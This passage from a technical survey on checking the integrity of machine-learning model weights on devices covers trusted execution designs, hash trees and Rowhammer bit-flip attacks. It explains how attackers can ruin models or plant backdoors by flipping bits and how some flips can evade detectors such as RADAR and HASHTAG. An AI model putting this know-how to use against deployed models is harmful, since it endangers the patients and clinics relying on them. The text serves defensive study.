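An inference through VECODI took 1,161.76 ms on average, compared with 1,160.93 ms for the baseline. Unlocking and relocking the memory and erasing temporary data added the extra 0.83 ms, or 0.07%. The baseline for this test ran in the normal world because the full model didn't fit in secure memory.

| Operation | Average time | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
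| Authorize | 457.03 ms | When the user or limit changes |
| Create | 76.57 ms | Once per session |
| Execute, without a proof | 1,161.76 ms | For each inference |
| Signing the proof | 230.38 ms | For each inference that needs a proof |
| Destroy | 2.64 ms | Once per session |

The 0.07% figure leaves out the 230.38 ms for the signature. Kiri and colleagues argue that the baseline would also have to sign its results, so signing adds the same time to both. That is fair when comparing two secure designs. But if a manufacturer's monitor doesn't currently sign its results, the time per inference would rise from about 1,161 ms to 1,392 ms, or by 20%.

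The true increase for such a monitor may be even larger, because the baseline also checks the signature on each request. That check is probably slow, since Authorize does little else and takes 457 ms. Kiri and colleagues did not publish a time for the same model with no security.

Using a secret key shared between the monitor and the verifier would be much faster. PEARTS, a related system on the same type of chip, uses one. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) reports that PEARTS took at most 0.14 ms to produce the authenticated report and restore the chip's settings. But anyone who has the shared key to verify proofs can also forge them. Kiri and colleagues suggest making the manufacturer the only verifier, but the clinic would then have to ask the manufacturer about every result.

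### A second without interrupts

Interrupts stay off while the inference code runs, which can take more than a second on this board. A heart monitor that takes readings on a timer interrupt would miss all the readings in that time, and a motor controller could miss an emergency stop. The inference code can't use interrupts either, so it has to keep checking the sensor for new data.

Kiri and colleagues also suggest processing several sensor readings in one call to Execute. With ten readings, signing would add only about 23 ms per result, but the device could ignore interrupts for more than ten seconds.

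PEARTS avoids the problem by letting other tasks interrupt the measured code. The secure world receives each interrupt first, locks the code's memory, records the time and then passes control to the other task. Each switch takes about a microsecond. If another task touches the locked memory, PEARTS records the event in the signed report and lets the task continue, in case it is urgent. The verifier can then reject the result, so malware can invalidate a proof at any time but can't hide the interference.

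In tests with a single task, PEARTS made programs 10.6% to 19.8% slower, and the overhead grew as more tasks ran. Its secure-world code is 569 lines long. Joia Neto and colleagues did not test neural networks, so the slowdown for a model like VECODI's is unknown. Even so, the PEARTS approach would be better for a monitor with other urgent work. VECODI suits a device that can stop everything else for a second, such as a camera that classifies one image a minute.

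### The security tests

Kiri and colleagues ran one test for each type of attack they considered. Ordinary software tried to read the decrypted layers and to overwrite the locked code, and the hardware blocked both attempts. The secure world rejected a repeated request, a request over the usage limit, and a request with a forged hash.

These tests confirm that the main barriers were switched on. They don't cover the weaker points in the design, such as an interrupt between hashing and locking or a DMA transfer during Execute. Resets are another weak point, because if the device restarts during a session, decrypted layers may remain in ordinary memory, where malware can read them. Kiri and colleagues propose clearing that memory at every start, which protects the model's secrecy.

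The team also built a complete image classifier with a camera. It averaged 1,428.42 ms over ten inferences, compared with 1,427.57 ms for the baseline, so the difference was also small with a real sensor.

VECODI's design covers only one physical attack, copying the flash, so it has no defence against a voltage glitch that makes the processor skip a check. An attacker who holds the device could also replace the camera and feed the model any image.

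### SecDeep: locking a model on a phone-class chip

*SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) had already combined a hash check with a memory lock on a more powerful chip. It keeps the user's data secret and protects the model from changes, while a graphics processor does most of the computation. The model doesn't have to be secret, so it stays in ordinary memory.

The model's provider supplies a hash, and code in the secure world checks the model against it during loading. SecDeep then hides the model's memory from the operating system. Phone-class processors use page tables to translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations. SecDeep makes the operating system's page tables read-only and sends every requested change to the chip's most privileged firmware, which blocks any that would expose the model.

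The operating system can therefore keep running during an inference, with interrupts on. Microcontrollers have no page tables, so VECODI can't use this method. SecDeep's lock is also more complicated than VECODI's, because it has to catch every way of changing or replacing a page table, while VECODI's depends on a short hardware list that ordinary software can't edit.

Liu and colleagues tested seven image models of 5 to 138 MB. SecDeep ran them 16 to 172 times faster than the processor alone, but with 3 to 5 times the delay of an unprotected graphics processor. Switching between worlds and encrypting the user's data caused most of the delay, so a system that only needed to protect the model might be faster. The results are provisional because the graphics driver was not fully open source, and the team had to simulate secure access to the graphics processor.

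The hash check added less than 8% to the loading time, even for the largest models. However, the prototype used MD5, an old hash function. With MD5, as with SHA-1, a dishonest supplier could prepare two models with the same digest. SHA-3, the function suggested in the design, has no known weakness of this kind, but the prototype's timings may not apply to it.

SecDeep's count of trusted code needs the same caution as VECODI's. Liu and colleagues report 1,015 trusted lines, compared with 232,000 for the full inference framework. But their breakdown lists 2,601 new lines in the secure-world operating system and the privileged firmware, and neither figure includes those components' existing code.

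SecDeep also doesn't define a proof of execution. Liu and colleagues say the device can sign its results and call this trivial, but they don't specify what the signature should cover. To tie the result to the model and prevent replay, the signature would have to cover the result, the model's hash and a fresh challenge from the clinic.

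## Checking models too large for secure memory

SecDeep hashed models of up to 138 MB, but a language model on a phone can take up several gigabytes. Suppose a nurse's phone uses a 4 GiB language model to summarise patients' notes. If one processor core can hash 1 GB per second, hashing the whole file takes about 4.3 seconds. The nurse might accept that delay once a day, but not before every summary.

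The model also doesn't fit in the memory that TrustZone usually protects. In *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated that even MobileNet needs 133.1 MB of secure memory. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world, provided 16 MB. They solved this on a Raspberry Pi by configuring a larger secure region. Doing the same for a 4 GiB model would make half the memory of an 8 GiB phone permanently unavailable to other apps.

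Many phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for neural-network arithmetic, which fetches weights directly from main memory rather than through the main processor. If the main processor hashes the model an hour before the NPU reads it, an intruder has that hour to change the model.

### Hash trees

To use an ordinary digest, the device has to read the whole file before it can confirm any part of it. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets it check one block at a time. The developer splits the model into blocks and hashes each one to get a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, and so on until a single digest remains, the root. For four blocks with leaves L₀ to L₃,

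root = H(H(L₀ ‖ L₁) ‖ H(L₂ ‖ L₃)).

To check the block behind L₂, the device hashes that block, hashes the result together with L₃, hashes that result together with H(L₀ ‖ L₁), and compares the final value with the root. It doesn't need the other three blocks. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) also uses a four-leaf tree, but to cover several users' results with one hardware signature. Each user can check their own result without seeing anyone else's.

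The hash tree for a 4 GiB model split into 4 KiB blocks has 2³² / 2¹² = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. Each level halves the number of digests, so the root is 20 levels above the leaves, and checking a block takes 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Only the 32-byte root needs protected storage. The rest of the tree, about 64 MiB, can stay in ordinary flash, because a check that uses an altered digest will produce a root that doesn't match the protected one.

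The block's number determines the order of each join. Block 13 is odd, so its leaf goes on the right, after leaf 12. Halving 13 and rounding down gives 6, which is even, so the result goes on the left at the next level. The next numbers are 3, 1 and then 0 for the remaining levels. An attacker therefore can't swap two genuine blocks, since each would follow the wrong path.

SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte steps. Hashing a 4 KiB block takes 65 steps, including one for padding, and joining two digests takes two. Checking a single block along its whole path requires 20 joins, which brings the total to 105 steps. If the device reads the model in order and keeps the digests it has already checked, it does each join only once, and the tree adds 3% to the work. Several cores can also hash different blocks at the same time, whereas ordinary SHA-256 has to process a file from start to finish.

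### Checking at the start or on each read

Linux offers two versions of this method. dm-verity protects a whole read-only disk partition, and fs-verity protects individual read-only files, so fs-verity suits a model that the nurse's phone downloads later better. In both, the kernel checks each block against a hash tree when reading it from storage, and returns an error if the check fails. Each tree node usually holds 128 digests instead of two, so a 4 GiB model needs three levels of nodes instead of 20.

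The root hash still has to come from somewhere that an attacker who can change files can't write to. With dm-verity, a signed start-up configuration can supply it. With fs-verity, the phone also needs software that compares the file's digest with a reference digest or verifies a signature on the file's digest. Without that check, an attacker could install a different model with its own valid hash tree.

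As with IMA, the kernel doesn't check the data again once it is in memory. Checking each block as it is read stops a file attacker from changing the file between the hash and the load, but it doesn't stop a system attacker.

Checking weights as they leave memory takes much more computation. Most language models use nearly all their weights to produce each token, so at five tokens per second, the phone would have to hash more than 21 GB every second.

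| When the device hashes | Hashing for a 4 GiB model | Wait before the first block is usable | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file at the start | 4 GiB per load | The whole file | Until the app unloads the model |
| Each block as it leaves flash | Up to 4 GiB per load | One block | As long as the block stays in memory |
| Each block as the NPU reads it | About 4 GiB per token | One block | Almost none |

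A phone could instead check the whole model at the start and repeat the check every few minutes, which would also catch memory faults.

Block-by-block checking can find a bad block after the model has started producing text. A model that uses all its weights for every token will reach the bad block before it produces its first word. But a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so it might reach the bad block halfway through a summary. The app then has to withdraw text that the nurse may already have read.

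### Hashing on a graphics processor

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, an Intel Labs study, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose hashing a model on the graphics processor that will run it. They address servers and models of 100 GB or more, not phones. The graphics processor can check a model larger than its own memory because it loads and hashes one chunk at a time, freeing the memory before it loads the next. It then combines the hashes into a tree.

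Spoczynski and Melara's estimates for ordinary processors are inconsistent. They estimate that hashing 100 GB takes several minutes. They also estimate that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 GB takes 50 to 100 hours, which is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, or 36 to 72 seconds for 100 GB.

They claim that checking a model on a graphics processor takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is possible only if the model is already in the graphics processor's memory. They put the speed of the link from main memory at 32 GB per second, so moving each gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds. Checking a 100 GB model from main memory would therefore take at least three seconds, which is still much less than several minutes.

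The more important benefit is a shorter gap between checking the model and using it. If the main processor hashes a model and then sends it to the graphics processor, an intruder can change it on the way. Hashing on the graphics processor prevents this, provided that the processor hashes the same copy it will run. The paper's sample code instead reads the file once to hash it, then again to load it into main memory. It also marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with a reference digest, and leaves the signature check optional.

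Duddu and He avoid the gap in a server design that combines an Intel TEE with an Nvidia graphics processor. They hash the weights once at start-up and reuse the result for every inference, relying on the TEE to prevent later changes to them. For data too large to keep in protected memory, they check each part against the stored digest when the program reads that part.

A phone's graphics processor usually shares main memory with the other processors, so the model does not have to be sent to it over a slow link. But the ordinary operating system usually controls the graphics processor, so an attacker who controls that system could report any digest.

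### Tessera: encrypted weights that an attacker can change

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) shows how exposed weights are in shared memory. On an Nvidia Jetson board, a program with administrator rights found the weights of three models in memory and copied every byte, without needing a software vulnerability.

Tessera puts a decryption circuit between main memory and the NPU. The weights stay encrypted in main memory, and the circuit decrypts each 64-byte piece as the NPU fetches it. The decrypted weights go into the NPU's on-chip memory, which the main processor can't read. A system attacker who copies main memory or a physical attacker who probes the memory chips gets only encrypted data.

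The circuit uses AES, a standard cipher, in counter mode. It encrypts a counter based on the memory address to produce a keystream S, a string of bits that looks random. If C is the encrypted weight, the original weight is

M = C ⊕ S,

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of C wherever S has a 1. Because S doesn't depend on the weights, the circuit can compute it while it waits for C to arrive. On three boards, producing 64 bytes of keystream took 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds, compared with 38.7 to 71.6 nanoseconds for a memory read. Naskar projects that Tessera would reach 98.4% of the maximum memory speed. No Tessera chip exists, however. The AES timings come from software on ordinary processors, and the memory speed comes from a model that leaves out details such as competition for the memory bus.

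Counter mode hides the weights but doesn't prevent changes. Suppose an attacker flips some bits of C, marked by 1s in a pattern D. The circuit then computes

(C ⊕ D) ⊕ S = M ⊕ D,

so exactly the same bits flip in the weight. For example, an 8-bit weight of 3 is 00000011 in binary. If the attacker flips the first bit of the encrypted version, the NPU receives 10000011, which is −125. The attacker doesn't need the key or the keystream.

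An attacker who knows the original weight M can replace it with a chosen value M\* by using D = M ⊕ M\*. Many products use publicly available models, so an attacker may know every weight and be able to rewrite the whole model without decrypting anything. Naskar discusses changes by a physical attacker, but a system attacker could make the same changes because the encrypted weights are in ordinary memory.

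Naskar calls this missing integrity protection the highest-priority gap to close before Tessera could go into production. The proposed fix adds an authentication code, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute, to each 64-byte piece. A hash tree covers the codes, and its root is stored in a secure part of the chip. If a check fails, the circuit stops the transfer. Naskar leaves the full design and its timing to future work.

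A 4 GiB model has about 67 million 64-byte pieces, so storing a 16-byte code for each would take 1 GiB. Using 4 KiB blocks would reduce that to 16 MiB, but the NPU would then have to fetch a whole block to check any part of it. Naskar calculates that fetching 4 KiB at a time means reading up to 32 times as much data as needed for the smallest layers of an image model. No extra data is read when part of a layer fills a whole block, as in large attention and fully connected layers. Language models consist mostly of such layers, so larger blocks would probably suit them better.

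The design might not need a tree. A tree detects when an old value has been put back in place of a new one, which is useful for memory that changes, but a model's weights don't change while it runs. If each version of the model had its own key and each block's authentication code also covered the block's address, only one value would be valid at each address.

Neither a tree nor authentication codes would stop an attacker from replacing the entire model. In Tessera, the developer uses a particular device's public key to encrypt the model's key together with a hash that identifies the approved app. Anyone can use that public key, so a system attacker could encrypt a different model under a new key, package that key in the same way and give it to the genuine app. To prevent this, the developer would have to sign the package. The signature should also cover the tree's root and a version number,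 so that the device can reject old models.

### TZ-LLM: loading a language model in a pipeline

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, EuroSys 2026) is designed to stop users and malicious apps from stealing a model's weights. It uses existing TrustZone hardware and moves the whole model into secure memory only when the phone needs the model.

The tests ran on a board with a Rockchip processor. With the simplest approach, an 8 GB version of the Llama 3 language model took 11.6 seconds to prepare. Clearing enough contiguous memory took 4.2 seconds, reading the weights from flash took 4.1, and decrypting them took 0.9. Starting the software took most of the rest. Processing a 512-token prompt then took 164 seconds, because the secure world had no access to the NPU.

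TZ-LLM does much of this work at the same time. The model's layers run in a fixed order, so the software always knows which weights it will need next. While one layer runs, the phone prepares later ones in four steps:

1. The ordinary operating system frees some memory next to the existing secure region.
2. It reads encrypted weights from flash into that memory.
3. The secure world extends its protected region over the memory, which shuts out the ordinary operating system.
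4. The secure world decrypts the weights.

After each answer, TZ-LLM keeps the weights of the first few layers in secure memory if there is room, so the next answer can start sooner. It releases the last layers first, because TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions.

Ordinary apps need the NPU too. Moving its full driver into the secure world would add about 60,000 lines of trusted code, and restarting the driver at every switch would take 32 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues instead wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only runs jobs, and left scheduling to the ordinary driver. When a secure job's turn comes, the secure driver blocks the ordinary operating system from the NPU's controls. It then waits for any ordinary job to finish before letting the NPU read secure memory. It also checks sequence numbers so that a hostile scheduler can't repeat or reorder secure jobs.

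They tested four models of 1.0 to 7.9 GB on conversations, summaries and phone-control tasks.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Speed after that |
|---|---|---|
| Secure world without the pipeline or NPU | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
| Unprotected model loaded from flash | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

TZ-LLM took 8.1% to 21.2% longer than an unprotected model already in memory to produce the first token of a summary or phone-control task. The overhead rose to between 2.5 and 3.7 times for conversations, because their prompts are shorter and the phone has less computation to do while it loads the weights. A nurse summarising long notes would therefore notice the delay less than one asking quick questions.

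Some of these protections concern only secrecy, and others also help with integrity:

| Protection | Keeps weights secret | Prevents or detects changes |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model file | Yes | Not by itself |
| Secure memory | Yes, from software | Yes, from software, after step 3 |
| Checks on NPU jobs | Yes | Yes, for the order and contents of jobs |
| Secure boot | Indirectly | Yes, for the secure world's code |
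| Checksums on loaded data | No | Depends on the checksum and where its reference is |

Everything between flash and step 3 passes through the ordinary operating system, so the checksums matter most for a model check. Wang and colleagues say that the secure world uses them to detect forged data. In their security analysis, they don't name the algorithm or say where the reference values are. A checksum designed for accidental errors wouldn't reliably detect forgery, because an attacker can adjust the data to match it. A cryptographic digest would work if its reference were in protected storage or carried the developer's signature. The secure world also has to compute the digest after step 3, since the ordinary operating system could otherwise change the weights after the check.

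The reported timings may not include computing such a digest, as hashing isn't among the pipeline's listed steps. At 1 GB per second per core, hashing 8 GB would occupy four cores for two seconds. Some of the hashing could happen while the phone reads from flash, but clearing memory and decrypting weights also use the same cores.

An ordinary digest isn't complete until the last weights arrive, but it could still fit into the pipeline. The secure world could start computing before then and hold back the first token until the digest matches. One digest per layer would be more practical when some layers are already in secure memory, as it would be for AttestLLM. The check should also cover the saved start-up state, which includes the tokenizer that converts text into tokens. A tampered tokenizer could change a summary even if every weight were correct.

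The hospital would still need a signature that ties the summary to the model, as in VECODI. TZ-LLM also does not defend against an attacker with physical access who reads or alters the memory chips.

### Protected virtual machines and realms

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole model in a protected virtual machine instead of the secure world. As in AttestLLM, a small hypervisor isolates the virtual machine from Android. The hypervisor also stops other components from reading the virtual machine's memory, gives the virtual machine direct access to the NPU, and resets the NPU before anything else uses it.

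A virtual machine can use scattered pages of memory, so the phone doesn't have to clear a continuous region. Wang and colleagues rejected this approach partly because the extra address translation slows other apps all the time. In their tests, the slowdown averaged 2.0% and reached 9.8% at worst. ASGARD, which does use a virtual machine, can run the NPU maker's existing driver unchanged.

ASGARD's protection added 2.01% to the time MobileNet took to classify an image. A small text-generating model was 33.9% slower at first, because operations the NPU didn't support had to run on the main processor, and each switch required an exit from the virtual machine. Grouping those operations cut the overhead to 3.3%. Moon and colleagues gave the virtual machine 512 MB of memory, so these results don't show how ASGARD would handle a 4 GiB model.

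To protect integrity, ASGARD first requires the virtual machine's software to carry the model provider's signature. The provider checks an attestation, then sends the model over an authenticated connection. Before shutting down, the virtual machine encrypts the model with a key that stays the same across restarts, then saves the encrypted copy in ordinary storage. If the encryption also authenticates the data, the virtual machine will detect a changed copy, but it would still need separate protection against rollback to an older copy saved under the same key.

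The ordinary operating system still delivers the NPU's interrupts, which signal to the driver that a job has finished. Moon and colleagues note that an attacker could send one early, causing the next operation to use incomplete results. They think it would be difficult to leak weights this way, but the approved model could still give the nurse a wrong summary, even with its weights unchanged.

*GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to run a model with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). CCA adds protected virtual machines called realms, which are separate from both the normal world and the secure world. A realm can use as much memory as the phone can spare and return it afterwards. CCA can also encrypt that memory, which would protect the weights from someone probing the memory chips.

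No CCA hardware was available, so Siby and colleagues used Arm's simulator. A 16 MB image model needed about 1.6 times as many instructions in a realm as in an ordinary virtual machine. The simulator doesn't model real timing, so this ratio doesn't show how much slower the model would run in a realm. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that phones still lacked hardware for confidential virtual machines.

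Siby and colleagues designed an attestation step but couldn't implement it, because the simulator lacked the necessary security module. In their design, the model's provider checks the realm's report before sending the model, so the realm's initial measurement can't include the model. Siby and colleagues also describe reports with measurements taken while the realm runs, so the realm could hash the model on arrival and include its digest in a later report. A hospital that wants to know which model is summarising its patients' notes would need to request that later report.

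## Memory faults that change weights after the check

The checks described so far rely on memory keeping what the processor wrote to it, but the main memory of computers and phones doesn't always do so. A program that reads its own data often enough can flip bits in data stored nearby, even if that data belongs to another program. This effect, called Rowhammer, can change a model's weights after the device has checked them. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the model and often doesn't need physical access to the device.

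### How reading memory can change it

Main memory usually consists of DRAM chips, which hold each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Each time the processor opens a row to read it, cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program makes the processor open the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose its charge, which flips its bit.

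Newer memory can be easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of openings needed fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4, its successor, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Chip makers have added circuits that watch for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but several research teams have bypassed these circuits.

Few memory cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, cite a test of 40 DDR4 modules in which between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits flipped, with a median of 33. An attacker therefore needs a program running on the same device, and the victim's weights have to be stored in weak cells.

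This attacker doesn't quite match any of the three levels used so far. They may need only an ordinary app, so they have less control than a system attacker, yet they cause a hardware fault. Voltage and electromagnetic faults, by contrast, generally require physical access to the device.

Bit flips in memory leave the model file intact. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBBIN* that the flips exist only in the loaded copy and disappear when the program reloads the model. Suppose the ward computer checks its model at eight in the morning and a bit flips at nine. A technician who hashes the file on the disk at ten will get the right digest, and restarting the computer will remove the evidence. To find the fault, the technician would have to hash the copy of the weights in memory that the analysis program is using.

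### What one flipped bit does

Many models on small devices store each weight as an 8-bit integer in two's-complement form. With bits b₇ to b₀ and a scaling factor Δ, the weight is

W = (−2⁷b₇ + 2⁶b₆ + … + 2b₁ + b₀) · Δ.

For example, if a weight is stored in two's complement as 11111010 with a scale of Δ = 0.01, the integer is −128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 2 = −6 and the weight is −0.06. If the top bit flips to 0, the −128 disappears, so the integer becomes 122 and the weight becomes 1.22, which is about 20 times as large in magnitude and has the opposite sign. If the lowest bit flips instead, the weight only changes to −0.05.

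Attackers who can choose which bits to flip mostly choose top bits. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) examines an attack that uses the model's own gradients to find the most damaging bits. Of 1,000 flips selected this way in ResNet-18, an image classifier, 897 changed a top bit from 1 to 0, and 860 were in weights between −32 and 0. Ten such flips cut the model's accuracy from about 70% to 0.18%, while a hundred random flips lowered a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

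Floating-point weights can change far more. A 16-bit floating-point number stores a power of two, the exponent, separately from its digits. Flipping the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277.

### Flips in real memory

Li and colleagues changed the bits in software, as most studies of these attacks do. This method shows how much damage a flip would do, but not whether an attacker could cause it. Several teams have changed models by flipping bits in real memory.

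Lin and colleagues tested three Nvidia graphics processors, spending about 30 hours on each of four memory banks per device. They caused eight bit flips on an A6000 workstation card and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. They used four of these flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two hit the top exponent bit and reduced average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. The other two hit less important bits and had almost no effect. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, each with the model at a different place in memory, although eight attempts were enough to cause nearly all of the damage.

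The attack also worked only when the attacker and the victim shared the card and error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory correct a single flipped bit. It is off by default on this card, and turning it on takes 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a shared machine that runs anything important.

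Ruining a model is easier than controlling it, because the bits an attacker wants to flip are rarely in weak cells, and hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't choose. ROBBIN first maps a memory module's weak cells, then plans a backdoor around all the flips the module will produce. Roy and colleagues tried this on a desktop computer with three DDR4 modules and two small image classifiers. The backdoored classifiers put about 90% of images carrying the attacker's trigger into the attacker's chosen class, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%.

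The flips account for only part of that 90%, because the trigger is a patch optimised by the attacker that fools even an untouched model fairly often. On one module, the success rate against the 8-bit version of the smaller classifier was 95% with the flips and 62% without them. For the full-precision version, the rates were 90% and 49%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91% to about 85%, a drop that hospital staff might not notice.

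An attacker planning a backdoor with ROBBIN has to know the model's weights. To ruin a model with CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, the attacker needs to know only its architecture. CoarseHammer targets the few small sets of numbers that quantised models keep at higher precision, such as the biases added to each layer's output and the weights that normalise a language model's internal values. A bias is often a 32-bit integer, so its high bits are worth far more than those of an 8-bit weight, and it affects every output of its channel. Flips in the low bits change little, but a few dozen random flips among these numbers are usually enough to ruin a model.

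In simulations where every bit flip succeeded, CoarseHammer reduced four language models to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, using no more than 64 flips. On a real desktop, the median attack lowered all four models' accuracy on a four-choice test from between 56.5% and 63.3% to 25%, which is chance. The accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. Users would probably notice a language model performing at chance, so the attack is mainly a way to disable a model.

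These three experiments all used desktops or workstations. Lin and colleagues list earlier attacks that also flipped bits in phone memory, including one that worked through the phone's graphics processor. Those attacks didn't target machine-learning models, so they don't show that someone could plant a backdoor in the model on a nurse's phone. The heart monitor and the pump sensor keep their models in flash and working memory inside the microcontroller, not in DRAM, where Rowhammer occurs.

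### Checking weights during inference

Several defences check weights while the model runs. RADAR (2021) and *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) use signatures much smaller than a SHA-256 digest. RADAR covers the weights in every layer, while HASHTAG protects a few chosen layers. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that the model is behaving abnormally.

| | RADAR | HASHTAG | BitShield |
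|---|---|---|---|
| What the device stores | 2 bits per group of weights (5.6 KB for ResNet-18) | An 8-bit hash and a 256-byte table per chosen layer (up to 1.3 KB) | A normal range for one value, and numbers masked with a checksum of the code |
| When it checks | As weights arrive from memory, at every inference | During every inference | During every inference |
| Reported detection | About 9.6 of 10 flips in ResNet-18 | Every attacked model, with 1 to 5 layers protected | 97.51% of attacks on average |
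| Added time | 1.8% for ResNet-18, in a simulation | Under 1% on an embedded board | 2.47% on average |
| Attacker who knows the scheme | Detection holds up if the key and grouping stay secret | No test of an attacker who avoids the protected layers | Included in the tests |

RADAR adds up the weights in a group to get a sum M and keeps two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose M is 300, so that S_A = 1 and S_B = 0. If the −6 from the earlier example becomes 122, M rises by 128 to 428, S_B changes to 1, and the check fails. Two top bits that flip in the same direction change M by 256, which leaves S_B alone but changes S_A. Two that flip in opposite directions cancel out.

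An attacker who knows how RADAR checks weights could hide each bit flip by adding a second one. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to decide which weights to subtract instead of add, and builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who made ten extra flips to cancel the first ten. Detection fell sharply when groups contained neighbouring weights, but stayed near its usual level when the weights were spread out. The attacker could also avoid top bits, but would then need about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to a smaller model. RADAR needs a third signature bit to detect these flips reliably.

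When a group of weights fails the check, RADAR sets the whole group to zero and keeps running the model. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.18% to about 61%, still well below its original 70%. Li and colleagues also mention stopping to load a clean copy, which is the better choice for a medical device because nobody has tested or approved the model with zeroed weights.

HASHTAG feeds a layer's bytes x₁, x₂ and so on through a secretly ordered chain,

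hₙ = T(hₙ₋₁ ⊕ xₙ),

where T is a table that shuffles the numbers 0 to 255. Since T never sends two inputs to the same output, a single changed byte always changes the final hash. If two or more bytes change, a later change can undo an earlier one, with a probability of 1 in 256. An 8-bit hash would be useless against someone who could calculate it, so the order of the bytes has to stay secret.

The choice of layers is a bigger weakness. In HASHTAG, Javaheripi and Koushanfar protect the layers that the gradient-based attack is most likely to hit, then test against that same attack. Hashing five layers of their MobileNet was enough for perfect detection in these tests, but the other 48 layers had no hash. They assume that the attacker knows which layers are protected, yet the attack they test doesn't use this knowledge. An attacker who flipped bits only in the unhashed layers might need more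 flips, but HASHTAG would not detect them.

Abumandour and colleagues argue that CoarseHammer would evade both RADAR and HASHTAG because it attacks biases and normalisation weights, but they did not test this. Their claim is plausible for RADAR, which groups ordinary weights and concentrates on their top bits, and for HASHTAG when the damaged numbers are outside the hashed data. Both designs ignore random bit flips as too weak to matter, and CoarseHammer undermines that assumption.

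### When the checking code is damaged

A bit flip can also hit program code. Some developers compile a model into a stand-alone program that includes the checking code. Chen and colleagues flipped every bit of the code in 13 such programs, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the bits could each reduce the model to guessing when flipped. They also show how one flip can turn an instruction into an early return, so the program never reaches a later checksum comparison.

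BitShield's answer is to avoid relying on a separate comparison of the code's checksum. It stores some of the numbers for its own calculation in masked form, W ⊕ c₀, where c₀ is the checksum of the correct code. During each inference it calculates the current checksum c\* and computes

(W ⊕ c₀) ⊕ c\*.

This gives W only if c\* equals c₀. If the code has changed, the calculation uses wrong numbers, and its result will probably be abnormal.

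The calculation measures how strongly the model's last layers would have to change to turn the current answer into a random guess. Before release, the developer records the smallest, average and largest values on the training data, then extends each end of the range by 30% of its distance from the average. If the recorded values are 2, 4 and 8, the device accepts values from 1.4 to 9.2.

BitShield can therefore detect unanticipated attacks on weights and code, but it doesn't establish that the weights are the approved ones. A change that keeps the value within the range will pass, and an unusual but genuine input may raise a false alarm. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) object that the method doesn't work for quantised models whose gradients a device can't compute, which would rule out many models on phones. They also note that no existing defence covers bit flips in the shared mathematical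 libraries that many models use.

### How often to hash the weights

A SHA-256 digest of everything the developer approved, including biases and code, would detect all these changes, but processor time limits how often the device can recompute it. Suppose the device checks the model's blocks in rotation against a hash tree. If hashing the whole model takes h seconds on one core and the device checks each block every T seconds, the checks use a fraction h/T of the core. A flip goes undetected for T/2 seconds on average and T seconds at most, so halving the delay doubles the fraction of the core used.

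For the 4 GiB model on the nurse's phone, h was about 4.3 seconds. At five tokens per second, the choices look like this:

| Each block's turn comes every | Share of one core | Average delay | Most tokens before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| 1 minute | 7% | 30 seconds | 300 |
| 10 seconds | 43% | 5 seconds | 50 |

Rechecking the weights every ten minutes adds little overhead, but the app could produce several summaries in that time. It could mark each summary as provisional until every block has passed a check made after the summary was finished. It should also check the weights once more before unloading the model, because unloading destroys the evidence of any fault.

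Small models are much easier to recheck. If the ward computer's model takes up 10 MB, the same core can hash it in about 10 milliseconds. Hashing it every second would use 1% of the core and catch any changed bit within about a second. HASHTAG and RADAR would save little computation in that case, and they would miss more changes.

If checks follow a predictable schedule, as DeepAttest's timed checks do, an attacker who can observe it can time a fault for just after a check. Checking blocks in a secret random order makes this harder. RADAR has no such schedule because it checks weights as they are loaded for use, but to do so it uses a signature that detects fewer kinds of change.

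### Where TrustZone helps

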